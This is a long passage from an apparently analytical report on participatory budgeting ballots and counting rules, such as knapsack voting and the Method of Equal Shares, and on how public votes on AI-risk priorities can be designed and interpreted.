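| Vote | Limited choice | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, District 5 | 18% of the budget | 14% |
| New York City, District 8 | 20% | 12% |
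| Boston | 27% | 18% |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | 15% | 10% |

The knapsack winners were about 30% cheaper on average. But only 7% of Boston's voters and 30% of Cambridge's completed the extra ballot, so some of the difference may come from who volunteered.

In *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, Gelauff and Goel (2024) avoided this problem by comparing two ballots from the same person. Their data come from a Stanford platform that has hosted more than 150 budget votes, but only 17 had enough people who completed both a limited-choice and a knapsack ballot. Under limited choice, people chose significantly more expensive projects on average in 13 of the 17 votes and significantly cheaper ones in two, with no clear difference in the other two. The average gap was about 4% of the budget per project.

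Some of this gap would appear even if nobody thought about costs. A voter who has put two expensive favourites in the knapsack has room only for something cheap, while a voter with ticks to spare can add a third expensive project. Gelauff and Goel measured this effect by taking ranking ballots from 31 votes and using each voter's ranking to work out what that voter would have chosen with four ticks and with a knapsack. The four-tick choices were significantly more expensive in 18 votes and significantly cheaper in one.

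Seeing the running total also seems to lead people to choose cheaper projects. In six of eight votes, the projects people chose on a real knapsack ballot were significantly cheaper than those their own rankings would have produced under the same budget limit. They seem to have saved mainly on smaller items. The most expensive project on each person's ballot was significantly costlier under limited choice in five of the 17 votes and under knapsack in five others.

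To check whether the cheaper choices were also better, Goel and colleagues showed other voters pairs of projects and asked which gave the community more benefit per dollar. They scored each set of winners by the share of these answers that agreed with it minus the share that disagreed. In Cambridge, the knapsack winners scored 0.40 and the limited-choice winners 0.30, a gap of about three standard errors. In Boston, the scores were 0.26 and 0.20, too close to tell apart. Asking about benefit per dollar favours a ballot that makes people think about dollars, but value for money is what most organisers want from a budget.

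### Time, ease and preference

A knapsack ballot takes longer to fill in. When Boston used one as its official ballot in 2016, the median voter needed 86 seconds for ten projects, compared with 61 seconds for the limited-choice ballot a year earlier. Across 121 votes, Gelauff and Goel found that the abandonment rate was about four percentage points higher for knapsack ballots than for limited-choice ballots. Cities weren't assigned their ballots at random, though, and those that chose knapsack may have recruited voters differently.

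The length of the list was less of a problem. Each extra project added two to three seconds, and people were not significantly more likely to give up on longer lists. A list of 24 measures would therefore take about half a minute longer than a list of ten.

Fairstein and colleagues compared more kinds of ballot in their online experiment. Each person voted once, on a list of 10 or 20 projects, using one of six formats:

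- ticking up to five projects
- filling a knapsack
- ranking every project by value
- ranking every project by value for money
- dividing 100 points
- ticking every project that would deserve more than a set number of those points

Limited choice was the quickest, followed by the knapsack and the plain ranking, and ranking by value for money was the slowest. Participants then answered questions about the ballot they had just cast, and on average 58 of the 75 people in each group passed. People who had ranked projects remembered their answers best, and those who had divided 100 points remembered them worst. Participants also rated limited choice as the ballot that best captured their preferences, although it records less about those preferences than a ranking does.

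Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they had 180 students in Zurich vote on the same 24 projects six times, with a different ballot each time. The students most often recommended ranking five projects, or choosing five and dividing ten points among them. They rated unlimited approval as the easiest ballot but recommended it least, mainly because it didn't let them show their priorities. How well a ballot captured their preferences strongly predicted whether they recommended it, while its ease made almost no difference.

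Both results can be true. Fairstein's participants had used only one ballot, so they couldn't know what a different one would have let them express. The Zurich participants could compare ballots, but they were university students who had agreed to vote six times, and they are probably more patient than the general public.

On the Zurich ballot with no cap, the students ticked an average of 10.6 of the 24 projects, and the projects' totals were much closer together than on the other five ballots. The results of those five were very similar to one another, so asking for exactly five ticks separated the projects about as well as asking for rankings or points.

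Even without a cap, these students ticked fewer than half the projects, whereas people asked about AI risks often endorse nearly all the risks. Putting specific measures on the ballot might therefore reduce near-ties on its own. However, many AI measures would affect everyone, so voters may be less willing to leave them blank than a bike lane in another district.

### Greedy selection and Equal Shares

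Most cities count budget votes with a greedy rule. They sort the measures by number of votes and work down the list, funding each one that fits the remaining budget and skipping any that doesn't.

The greedy rule can leave a large minority with nothing. Suppose the budget is 100 and six AI measures cost 20 each. Of 100 voters, 80 support the same five measures and the other 20 support only the sixth. The greedy rule funds the majority's five measures, which use up all the money.

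The Method of Equal Shares divides the budget equally among the voters, so each has 1 unit to spend. A measure can win only if its supporters have enough money left to pay for it. They split the cost equally, except that anyone who can't afford an equal share pays whatever they have left. After each purchase, the organisers deduct the payments and look for another measure whose supporters can afford it.

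In the example, the 80 people in the majority each pay 20/80 = 0.25 per measure, so they can buy four before their money runs out. The 20 people in the minority pay 1 each and buy the sixth measure.

| | Greedy | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's measures funded | 5 | 4 |
| Minority's measure funded | No | Yes |
| Spent on what the 80 support | 100 | 80 |
| Spent on what the 20 support | 0 | 20 |

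The minority makes up 20% of the voters and controls 20% of the money. This fairness lowers the total. Under the greedy rule, 80 people each get five measures they voted for, for a total of 400. Under Equal Shares, 80 people each get four and 20 people each get one, for a total of 340.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the vote is for. If the 20 people work in an occupation that AI threatens and the sixth measure would protect them, Equal Shares guards against the majority outvoting them every year. But some AI risks, such as a large cyberattack on the power grid, threaten everyone. An organiser who wants to reduce those risks as much as possible has less reason to divide the money according to how many people support each measure.

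When measures differ in cost, organisers also have to decide which affordable one to buy first. Suppose one costs 40 and has 80 supporters, while another costs 10 and has 40 supporters. The first costs 0.50 per supporter and the second 0.25. If the organisers count every funded measure as an equal benefit, they buy the second one first because it costs less per supporter. If they assume that a measure costing four times as much brings four times the benefit, they buy the first one first because it has more supporters. Yang and colleagues report that cities using Equal Shares have generally made the second assumption. That assumption helps larger measures, but it treats a high price as evidence of a large benefit.

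### What happens to unspent money

The six-measure example uses the whole budget, which is unusual. According to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024), the basic method spends only 45% of the budget on average in real votes. The rest stays with voters because no remaining project has enough supporters to pay for it.

Suppose instead that 10 of the 20 minority voters support the sixth measure and the other 10 support a seventh, which also costs 20. Each group has only 10 to spend, so neither can buy its measure. The majority buys four measures as before, and 20 remains unspent.

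Organisers can deal with the leftover money in several ways:

- **Greedy top-up:** they spend it on the most popular measures that still fit.
- **Larger shares:** they pretend that each voter has slightly more money and run the method again from the start, repeating this until the winners would cost more than the real budget.
- **Carrying over:** they save it for the next vote.

The Polish town of Wieliczka used larger shares in its 2023 vote. According to *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023), the town stopped as soon as no further project could fit. If a round went over budget, the town kept the previous round's result.

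In the changed example, a greedy top-up spends the remaining 20 on the majority's fifth measure. Raising each voter's share to 1.25 gives the same result, because the majority can then afford its fifth measure while each minority group has only 12.5. Either way, the majority gets the whole budget, as it would under the greedy rule. Equal Shares therefore protects a minority only if its members agree on something they can afford. Organisers also need to announce in advance how they will use any leftover money.

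### Which rule gives a stable result

Fairstein and colleagues tested the effect of turnout by drawing random samples of their participants. The results were stable under Equal Shares but not under the greedy rule. Equal Shares also funded almost the same projects whichever of the six ballots people had used, so organisers could choose the easiest ballot without worrying much that it would change the outcome.

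However, stability can be a sign that votes have little effect on the outcome. A rule that ignored the ballots and funded the cheapest projects would be perfectly stable, and Equal Shares rarely funded expensive projects in this experiment.

The Zurich study suggests that favouring cheap projects doesn't fully explain why Equal Shares is more stable. Yang and colleagues counted how many of the 24 projects gained or lost funding when the ballot changed. The average was 1.69 under the greedy rule and 1.13 under Equal Shares. A greedy rule that ranks projects by votes per franc, which favours cheap projects, averaged 1.79. Favouring cheap projects did not make the greedy rule more stable, so the advantage of Equal Shares probably comes from how it divides the money among voters. The differences are less than one project, though, and all the votes came from the same 180 students.

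### Aarau's experience with Equal Shares

In June 2023, the Swiss city of Aarau used Equal Shares for its first participatory budget, worth 50,000 Swiss francs. The ballot listed 33 projects, and 1,703 people voted, about 12% of those eligible. Each voter divided ten points among at least three projects. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of the vote, and *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) summarises its findings.

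Equal Shares funded 17 projects, while the greedy rule would have funded only seven with the same votes and budget. The third and sixth most popular projects were expensive and lost their places to 12 cheaper ones. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, a page on a website about the method, the winners came from every district. The greedy rule would have funded only projects in the centre and projects serving the whole city.

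The count of winners exaggerates the difference, because both sets of projects had to fit the same 50,000 francs. Seventeen small projects may do more or less good than seven larger ones. The pattern seems to be general. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) compares the two rules on 811 sets of votes and finds that Equal Shares tends to fund more projects, but less popular ones.

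Researchers also surveyed residents before and after the vote. Pournaras reports that 26% more people preferred the new voting methods afterwards and 44% more found them fairer, including people whose favourite projects had lost. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The first survey had 3,593 participants and the second only 808, so those who stayed may have been more enthusiastic. The city had also worked hard to explain and promote the new method. Since nobody in Aarau voted under the greedy rule, we can't tell from the surveys whether any budget vote would have had a similar effect. Aarau also changed the ballot and the counting rule at the same time, so residents may have been reacting to either.

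Much of this evidence comes from advocates of the method. Pournaras argues for replacing majority voting and expects Equal Shares to become the "golden standard" for budget votes. Researchers from three universities helped Aarau run the process. Anyone with the ballots can check the number of winners, but the survey results depend more on how the researchers asked their questions and interpreted the answers.

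The Zurich experiment is a somewhat cleaner test of fairness, although one of its authors, Dominik Peters, helped invent Equal Shares. The students saw two sets of winners from simulated votes, labelled only A and B. They rated the fairness of each from 1 to 5, and the Equal Shares result averaged 3.61 and the greedy result 2.99. Yang and colleagues report that 87% considered Equal Shares fairer. That figure probably includes people who rated the two equally, because otherwise the remaining 13% would have had to rate the greedy result almost two points higher on average.

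Equal Shares is harder to explain. Among students who read a description of both rules, 87% said they understood the greedy rule well, compared with 49% for Equal Shares. They still rated Equal Shares fairer and more trustworthy. In a real dispute over money, losers might be less willing to trust a calculation they can't follow.

### Turning AI risks into measures with costs

These votes were all about local projects such as bike lanes and laptops for schools, so they give only indirect evidence about voting on AI risks. Pournaras suggests research funding and climate funds as further uses.

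The first difficulty is that a risk has no price, so the ballot has to list measures a government can pay for, such as a programme that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or an office that investigates AI incidents. Someone has to choose these measures and decide how large each should be before anyone votes. A voter who worries most about job loss can't express that if every measure on the ballot is about security.

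Organisers can leave part of the decision about size to the voters. Goel and colleagues describe a ballot on which people divide the budget themselves, and the organisers treat each unit of money as a separate item. With AI measures in place of their projects, their example has a budget of 10 and three voters:

| | Model testing (up to 5) | Incident office (up to 5) | Safety research (up to 10) |
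|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Second voter | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Third voter | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Result | 3 | 5 | 2 |

If a voter gives model testing four units, that counts as one vote for each of its first four units. The organisers then fund the ten units with the most votes. The first unit of safety research has three votes and nine other units have two each, so these ten use the whole budget.

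#### When the costs are guesses

A city can estimate the price of a playground from ones it has already built, but the cost of testing AI models depends on how many models companies release and how hard they are to test, and nobody knows either in advance.

Small errors in cost estimates can change the winners. In the six-measure example, the 20 minority voters have exactly 20 to spend. If officials price the sixth measure 5% higher, at 21, its supporters can't afford it. A greedy top-up then gives the money to the majority's fifth measure, and the minority gets nothing it wanted.

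The counting rule also gives proposers reasons to distort their estimates. Yang and colleagues note that the greedy rule is not very sensitive to cost, which encourages people to inflate budgets and bundle projects. Under Equal Shares, a cheaper measure needs fewer supporters, so proposers have a reason to understate costs. Aarau's residents knew this when they submitted their ideas, and the average proposal took up 48% less of the budget than is typical under the greedy rule, perhaps because people designed more economical projects. Independent estimates would be especially important for AI measures, which have few past costs for comparison.

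Voters also need some estimate of how far a measure would reduce the risk. They can see from its price what they would give up, but they can't judge value for money from the price alone.

#### Laws that cost the budget almost nothing

Many of the most important AI measures are laws. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents might cost the government very little, while the companies would pay most of the cost.

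Budget ballots handle cheap laws badly. If a reporting rule costs 1 out of a budget of 100, almost every voter can fit it within the budget, and a ballot with several such laws could produce the same near-tie as an approval vote. Under Equal Shares with 100 voters, one supporter could pay for the rule alone, even if the other 99 opposed it. A law that binds everyone needs wider consent, so organisers could vote on laws separately, with a fixed threshold for support, and use the budget ballot only for spending.

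#### One measure, several risks

A measure can reduce more than one risk, so support for it doesn't show which risk people care about. Suppose 30 people worry most about cyberattacks, 30 about AI-enabled weapons and 40 about job loss. If everyone names one risk, job loss comes first. If they choose between a retraining scheme and a testing programme that covers both cyberattacks and weapons, the testing programme wins 60 to 40. The second result is more useful to someone allocating money, but it would be wrong to report it as showing that cyberattacks or weapons are the public's top concern.

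Measures can also overlap. Two testing programmes might each find 60 of every 100 dangerous flaws, but if they find the same 60, paying for the second adds no safety. The usual counting rules add up the support for each measure as if its benefit didn't depend on the others. Fairstein and colleagues give the example of a voter who wants one new library but not two. Organisers can reduce this problem by merging measures that do the same job, or by allowing only one of them to win.

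#### Measures that work only above a minimum size

Some measures do little good until they reach a certain size. An incident office that can't afford night staff will miss incidents that happen at night. In the example with three voters, model testing receives 3 units. If a useful programme needs at least 4, then 30% of the budget is wasted. Organisers can avoid this by setting a minimum size or making each measure all-or-nothing.

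All-or-nothing funding creates a different problem under Equal Shares. A measure that costs 60% of the budget needs support from at least 60% of voters, even if those voters spend their entire shares on it. If an incident office costs that much and only 55% support it, they can't buy it, and the money may go to small measures instead. The greedy rule would fund the office if it had the most votes.

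Pournaras suggests dividing large projects into stages and funding them over several votes, as a city might extend a bike lane network. That works when each stage is useful by itself. A country could begin by testing only the most capable AI models and add others later, but a third of a secure laboratory would be of little use until later votes funded the rest.

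## What is put on the ballot and who fills it in

Organisers choose the options, the wording of the question and the people who answer it. A better ballot format can't correct a bad choice of any of these, and some formats make its effects worse.

### One risk listed twice

If an organiser replaces "cyberattacks" with two near-synonyms, such as "hacking" and "attacks on computer networks", it does little harm on an approval ballot because people can tick both. The other ballots are more sensitive to this change.

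If each voter has a limited number of ticks, splitting a risk into two entries can change the ranking. For example, say 40 of 100 people would have ticked cyberattacks and 30 would have ticked job loss. If cyberattacks is split in two and the 40 divide evenly, ticking one entry each, both entries get 20 and job loss moves ahead of them. If the 40 tick both entries, each gets 40, but the other risks lose up to 40 ticks because each of those voters has one fewer left for them.

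With quadratic voting, splitting cyberattacks into two entries lets a participant cast more votes on the topic with the same credits. The participant in the earlier example spent 64 of her 100 credits on cyberattacks and got 8 votes. If she spends 32 credits on each new entry, she gets about 5.7 votes on each, or 11.3 in total, √2 times as many as before. The split therefore hurts cyberattacks if the organisers rank single entries and helps if they add up votes by theme. She may also move credits from her other concerns. If each new entry worries her as much as the old one did, her sincere ballot has about 6.2 votes on each, and her votes on job loss and privacy loss fall from 4 each to 3.1.

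In a pairwise vote, a duplicate changes the win rate of every item on the list. Suppose 65 people rank cyberattacks first, job loss second and privacy loss last, while 35 rank job loss first, privacy loss second and cyberattacks last. If every pair comes up equally often and people split evenly between the two new entries, the win rates are:

| | Cyberattacks listed once | Cyberattacks listed twice |
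|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 65% | 60% for each entry |
| Job loss | 67.5% | 56.7% |
| Privacy loss | 17.5% | 23.3% |

Job loss drops out of first place even though nobody has changed their mind. It had the highest score because everyone picks it over privacy loss, and that win now counts for a third of its average instead of half. On a website where participants can add their own entries, a campaigner could do this deliberately by submitting a reworded version of a favourite.

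Organisers can look for duplicates before the vote and test for them afterwards. If they keep the individual answers, they can recalculate a pairwise ranking with each suspected duplicate left out in turn. If a risk then changes places with another, its rank depends on which entries were listed as well as on public opinion.

### Broad entries and lists that mix harms with remedies

Merging duplicates makes entries broader, which can also change the winner. Suppose 100 people have one tick each. Ten worry most about face recognition, ten about leaked data, ten about targeted advertising and 20 about job loss, and the other 50 spread their ticks across other risks. Job loss beats each of the three narrow entries by 20 to 10, but loses by 30 to 20 if the organiser combines them as "privacy loss". Neither list is wrong, but the organiser can reasonably check whether one team or one law could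 deal with each entry, so that all entries involve a similar amount of work.

Small differences in wording matter too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI risks on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, a method called best–worst scaling. Mental health got a low average, largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, meaning that the other two together were picked as most compelling about as often as least compelling. An organiser who had tested only the therapist message would have concluded that few people respond to mental health risks.

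A list that mixes harms with remedies can favour the remedies, as may have happened in the 2023 ranking with OpenAI. Organisers can avoid this by holding separate votes on harms and remedies. In the vote on remedies, they also need to specify who should act, because "stop false information" could be a demand on a government, a newspaper or the company that built the model.

### Asking who should do what

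For *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues chose ten harms that generative AI could cause in the news media, including misinformation, unemployment and addiction. Forty members of the American public each read three short stories set five years in the future, each about a different harm. After each story, they named four people or organisations that could help prevent the harm and said what each should do.

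This produced about 480 suggestions. The researchers merged similar ones and removed those that no policy could bring about, such as families holding interventions for relatives. The remaining 228 pairs covered 12 kinds of stakeholder and 41 kinds of action. For fake news, participants mostly wanted technology companies and publishers to prevent its creation, social media companies to stop its spread, and governments to punish offenders, a division of labour that a ranking with misinformation first would not have shown.

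Another 86 Americans then rated their agreement with the pairs from 1 to 7 and the pairs' priority as low, medium or high. Ratings on both scales skewed high. Average agreement was 5.65, and 48% of the priority ratings were "high", compared with 19% "low". Using specific proposals therefore did not remove the near-tie when people could still rate everything highly.

Separate scales for priority and agreement revealed some things that a single scale would have hidden. The statement that news publishers should limit their use of AI averaged 2.62 out of 3 for priority, but agreement with it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.22 points. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people considered the issue important but disagreed about the action. That is plausible, although a "high" priority rating from someone who opposes a proposal could mean either that the issue is urgent or that it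 is urgent to stop the proposal.

How often people suggested an action also did not reliably predict its priority. Governments were the responsible party in 27% of the suggested pairs but only 10% of those that reached the top five for a harm. Only one person suggested that technology companies should need users' consent before training personalisation systems on their data, yet this became one of the highest priorities for the harm it addressed, with average agreement of 6.24. Bans and strict limits consistently ranked near the bottom.

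The order within each list is uncertain because only about 16 people rated each pair. With a typical spread of 1.5 points, the 95% margin on average agreement is about ±0.7. The participants were also not a representative sample. The method is better suited to producing options that someone then checks before they go on a second, larger ballot. Some popular suggestions were impractical, and Barnett and colleagues considered others dangerous, such as having governments penalise people for sharing false information.

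### Why people give priority to smaller risks

Organisers sometimes assume that people who rank a small risk above a large one have misjudged the size of the risks. Friedman tested this in *Priorities for Preventive Action* with 3,000 Americans and 100 life-threatening risks, from cancer to asteroid collisions. Participants saw two risks at a time and answered questions such as which one killed more Americans, caused more harm, was more unfair to its victims, was more the government's responsibility, or deserved more federal money. Each person answered four of the nine questions, for 15 pairs each.

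People knew the relative size of the risks fairly well. They picked the deadlier risk 72% of the time, and the correlation between the public's ranking and actual deaths was 0.82. But perceived harm explained only about a third of the variation in spending priorities. When Friedman added unfairness and government responsibility, the model explained 83%. These are the ranks of five risks out of 100:

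| Risk | Priority for spending | Harm last year | Unfair to victims | Government's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| Terrorism | 3 | 58 | 2 | 2 |
| Cyberattacks | 17 | 42 | 34 | 4 |
| Smoking | 45 | 3 | 72 | 35 |
| Artificial intelligence | 88 | 95 | 93 | 69 |

Participants ranked terrorism third for spending, though they knew it killed relatively few people. They gave smoking a much lower priority than its death toll would suggest, probably because smokers take the risk themselves. When other ratings were the same, a risk rated ten points higher on unfairness tended to score about four points higher on priority. The same increase in government responsibility went with a rise of about 3.4 points in priority. For harm, the rise was 1.1 points, a result that could be due to chance.

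These correlations don't prove that judgements about fairness cause people's priorities. Friedman acknowledges that people may use such judgements to justify policies they support for other reasons. Views on the government's responsibility can also differ from support for government spending, so predicting one from the other isn't necessarily circular. Participants ranked nuclear war first for responsibility and 21st for spending. The survey had no question about how well money would work against each risk, so how much that affected the answers is unknown.

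The study is a good reason not to "correct" the result of a vote on AI risks by telling participants how severe each risk is. Someone who puts biased hiring software above a deadlier risk may know the likely death tolls and still think rejected applicants have a stronger claim to protection. Organisers can find out whether this is the case by asking about fairness and responsibility separately, although that makes the survey longer.

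AI's low place in the table needs careful interpretation. The survey took place years before ChatGPT and asked about harm in the previous year, so ranking AI 95th was probably reasonable. "Artificial intelligence" also names a technology, while most other entries named a way of getting hurt. People gave much higher priority to cyberattacks, which AI can make easier.

### AI beside other public issues

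AI still ranks fairly low among political issues. In the June 2025 survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, which covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the use of AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Saad (2026) reported in Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that voters' top priorities before the November 2026 US midterms were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

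EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports another poll, in which 1,119 adults could name several issues as among the most important to their vote. Of these adults, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% healthcare, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. In a different poll two weeks earlier, 91% of Americans considered AI guardrails important. Both results can be accurate, since people can want guardrails without basing their vote on them. Similarly, people can tick every AI risk on a ballot without wanting a government to put AI first.

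Comparing AI with other issues is also difficult because they overlap. Someone who fears losing a job to software could name unemployment, the economy or AI. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public sees AI as part of a wider set of pressures on jobs and relationships, and 57% of people in the five-country survey were concerned about AI's effect on employment. A low rank for "AI" may therefore understate how much people care about what AI does. But a ballot that lists only AI risks can't show whether the public would take money from hospitals to deal with the top-ranked risk.

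### The groups behind an average

Even a well-made list and a clear question can produce an average that describes hardly anyone. The Oxford vote's 64% for slowing down AI is an example, as the Civic AI Conference's results for three opinion groups show:

| Statement | Everyone | Group A (17 people) | Group B (21) | Group C (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down on AI | 64% | 31% | 79% | 100% |
| No replacing workers unless companies help them find new roles | 43% | 6% | 67% | 86% |
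| Offer AI tools to families caring for someone seriously ill, even if the tools are imperfect | 49% | 15% | 94% | 0% |

Most of group A did not support slowing down, but a policymaker who saw only the 64% might expect mild opposition spread across the groups. Groups B and C agreed on the first two statements but disagreed on the third, so a coalition that supports one priority may not agree on the next.

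The software formed these groups from people who voted alike, without using their age, job or income. This method would divide even random votes into groups with different answers, so some disagreement between the groups is inevitable. The groups were also very small. Group C had eight people, so its 86% must be six out of seven, because no other count rounds to that figure. The results are a useful warning about the average, but they don't show that the public has three camps of these sizes.

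Groups defined before the vote give a cleaner comparison. Friedman found that Democrats ranked climate change sixth as a priority for federal spending, while Republicans ranked it 69th. White participants ranked lethal force by police 58th, and other participants ranked it sixth. The overall rank, 42nd, matched neither group's. These gaps were among the widest in a list of 100 risks, so a repeat survey would probably find them somewhat smaller. The two parties' ranks differed by about 12 places on average.

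Organisers can publish results for each group next to the total, with the number of people who voted. They should choose the groups in advance, because if they choose afterwards, they can find a striking division in almost any set of answers.

### Giving more weight to the people most exposed

Reporting results by group doesn't settle how much each group should count. Most surveys weight answers so that the sample matches the population. If the sample has too few young people, for example, each young person's answer counts for more. Exposure weights instead give more than an equal say to people who face more of the harm.

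Suppose 100 people choose between job loss and cyberattacks as the first priority, and ten of them work in occupations that AI threatens. Nine of those ten choose job loss, as do 36 of the other 90, so cyberattacks win by 55 to 45. If the votes of those ten workers count three times each, job loss wins by 63 to 57. Job loss wins at any weight above 2.25, and publishing that number would let readers judge whether such a weight is reasonable.

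The case for extra weight depends partly on how well other voters represent the people at risk. Friedman's results give some reason for optimism, since participants gave priority to risks that seemed unfair to their victims, and few of them can have been victims of terrorism. But judgements of unfairness differ between groups, so the people most exposed to a risk can't rely on everyone else to see it as they do. White participants ranked police use of lethal force 59th for unfairness, while other participants ranked it 15th.

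Weighting votes by exposure is hard when the ballot lists many risks. A translator may be highly exposed to job loss but no more exposed than anyone else to cyberattacks, so her weight would have to change for each risk. Nobody can say who is most exposed to a catastrophe that would affect everyone. Whoever sets the weights could also choose the winner. A safer method is to recruit enough people from the exposed groups so that their answers can be reported separately, and then have the decision-maker explain any choice that goes against those answers.

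### Unfamiliar risks

People may be poor judges of risks they have never experienced. Friedman argues that Americans know which dangers are common because they see people around them get hurt. They know more people injured in traffic than in terrorist attacks. Nobody can learn about the risk of losing control of an advanced AI system this way.

In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, jobs and children were the most compelling themes, and existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, was the least. They suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. These explanations come mostly from research on other subjects, and the test couldn't show which of them, if any, applied. The researchers want to mobilise the public, so they tested which messages would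 make people act, for example by signing a petition, rather than what people thought a government should do first.

An unfamiliar risk may rank low because voters considered it and judged it unlikely, or because they don't know what the entry means. About 60% of people tell pollsters they are concerned about losing control of AI, so indifference alone doesn't explain the low score. Organisers can learn more by explaining the risks, letting people discuss them and then asking again.

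### How an assembly in Switzerland narrowed its list

The citizens' assembly that followed the Swiss survey let people learn about AI before they set priorities. Of the 734 survey respondents, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and the organisers selected 40 of them by a weighted random draw. According to the EPFL AI Center, 49% of the 177 volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44% of survey respondents, and a smaller share were on the political right. The draw overcorrected for education, leaving 37.5% of the assembly with a university-level education, and only slightly reduced the political difference.

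The first day covered how AI works and included a discussion with two members of parliament. On the second day, participants questioned experts, wrote down issues in small groups and held a preference vote that left eight clusters of issues.

On the third day, participants cut these clusters to five by argument. Each small group had to choose the five most important and give its reasons. It could also propose merging clusters if it explained how they were connected. The whole assembly then compared the groups' proposals, merged some issues into others, and dropped one as a separate theme but allowed its contents to come up elsewhere. On the last day, participants wrote proposals for each issue and voted on which to keep.

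This procedure deals with duplicates better than a ballot because the participants themselves decide which issues belong together and have to give reasons. However, it produced some very broad entries. One of the five covers access to AI, equality, healthy use, dependency and social contact. The assembly also didn't rank the final five.

The final list looks quite different from the survey's priorities:

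| Topic | Survey respondents who chose it as one of two priorities | Place in the assembly's final list |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 68% | Part of an issue on responsible practices |
| Uncontrolled or dangerous AI | about 40% | No issue of its own |
| Protecting workers | about 17% | An issue of its own |
| Equal access | about 10% | Part of an issue on access and healthy use |

Learning and discussion may have changed people's priorities, but the comparison can't prove it, because the assembly had different members from the survey sample and its task was to find issues on which it could write proposals. Participants also still expressed concern about uncontrolled AI in the report's preamble, where they called for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions. To isolate the effect of deliberation, the organisers would need to ask the 40 members the same two-tick question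 before and after the assembly, and ask similar people who hadn't attended the same question twice.

The 39 people who answered the exit survey reported, on average, a more favourable general view of AI than before. Some critics might suspect the organiser of bias, since the EPFL AI Center promotes AI research and one of its professors gave the main introduction. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people can't easily notice which arguments an organiser has left out. If the organiser invited speakers with opposing views and published their material, outsiders could check for omissions.

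### What governments do with the answers

A careful consultation can still have no effect. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three governments that asked for written comments on AI policy. Australia received 510 submissions in 2023. In 2024, the United States received 326 on AI models that anyone can download, and Colombia received 73 on a national plan for ethical AI.

The US, Colombian and Australian consultations all relied on people who happened to hear about them and felt able to answer. The US notice had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Colombia gave people just over a week to respond and didn't attach the draft plan to its announcement. Of its 73 responses, 42 came from academics. Australia allowed two months and held 11 small meetings and a larger virtual town hall with 345 participants.

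The governments heard only from people who chose to respond, so a count of those opinions would be weak evidence of what everyone else wants. Aaronson and Moreno criticise the governments for hearing from less than 1% of their populations, but self-selection is the more serious problem. A random sample of 1,000 people would also be far below 1% and could represent the public well.

The governments also differed in how they used the comments. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told the researchers that it had analysed the comments and included relevant ones, but the plan kept the draft's structure and content and didn't identify any changes. The US report mentioned the consultation but didn't explain how the comments had affected the report. Australia published a response that summarised people's concerns and connected them to planned measures,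 including a temporary expert group to advise on AI guardrails.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which they credit with creating the expert group partly because of the comments. A government can also listen to people and reject their advice for good reasons, but the public needs to see those reasons to know it wasn't ignored. An organiser of a vote on AI risks could promise in advance to publish a reply to each of the top five results, saying what will happen, who will do it and by when, or why nothing will happen. In an OECD survey that Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 32% thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

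## The same hundred people under five ballots

The studies in earlier sections used different lists, questions and people, so they can't show how much the ballot alone changes a vote on AI risks. An invented example can, because everything else stays fixed. Imagine 100 people who vote sincerely on five risks. They belong to three groups, and the numbers show how much each member of a group cares about each risk:

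| | A: Fraud | B: Disinformation | C: Job loss | D: Loss of control | E: Biased decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 people | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 35 people | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 people | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The squares of the numbers in each row add up to 100, so with 100 credits each, these numbers are also people's sincere quadratic votes. For the budget vote, each risk has one measure against it, and the measures cost 70, 40, 30, 30 and 20, in the order of the table. Each person chooses the set of measures with the largest sum of their numbers, within a total budget of 100.

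On the approval ballot, everyone ticks each risk they care about at all. In the pairwise vote, everyone compares every pair of risks, and a person who cares equally about two gives each half a win.

| Ballot | Fraud | Disinformation | Job loss | Loss of control | Biased decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (ticks) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Choose two (ticks) | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
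| Pairwise (win rate) | 86.25% | 73.75% | 36.25% | 31.25% | 22.5% |
| Quadratic (votes) | 570 | 490 | 305 | 350 | 205 |
| Knapsack (votes) | 20 | 80 | 80 | 65 | 35 |

If the organisers fund the measures with the most knapsack votes, the whole budget goes to those against disinformation, job loss and loss of control. Fraud gets no money, even though it comes first or ties for first on the other four ballots.

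### Why the order changes

The approval vote is a tie because everyone cares at least slightly about every risk. A stricter threshold would break the tie, but the order would depend on how strict it was. If people ticked only risks they rated 3 or more, job loss would get 80 ticks, loss of control 65 and biased decisions 35. If they ticked only those rated 4 or more, the totals would be 45, 20 and 35, and loss of control would drop to last.

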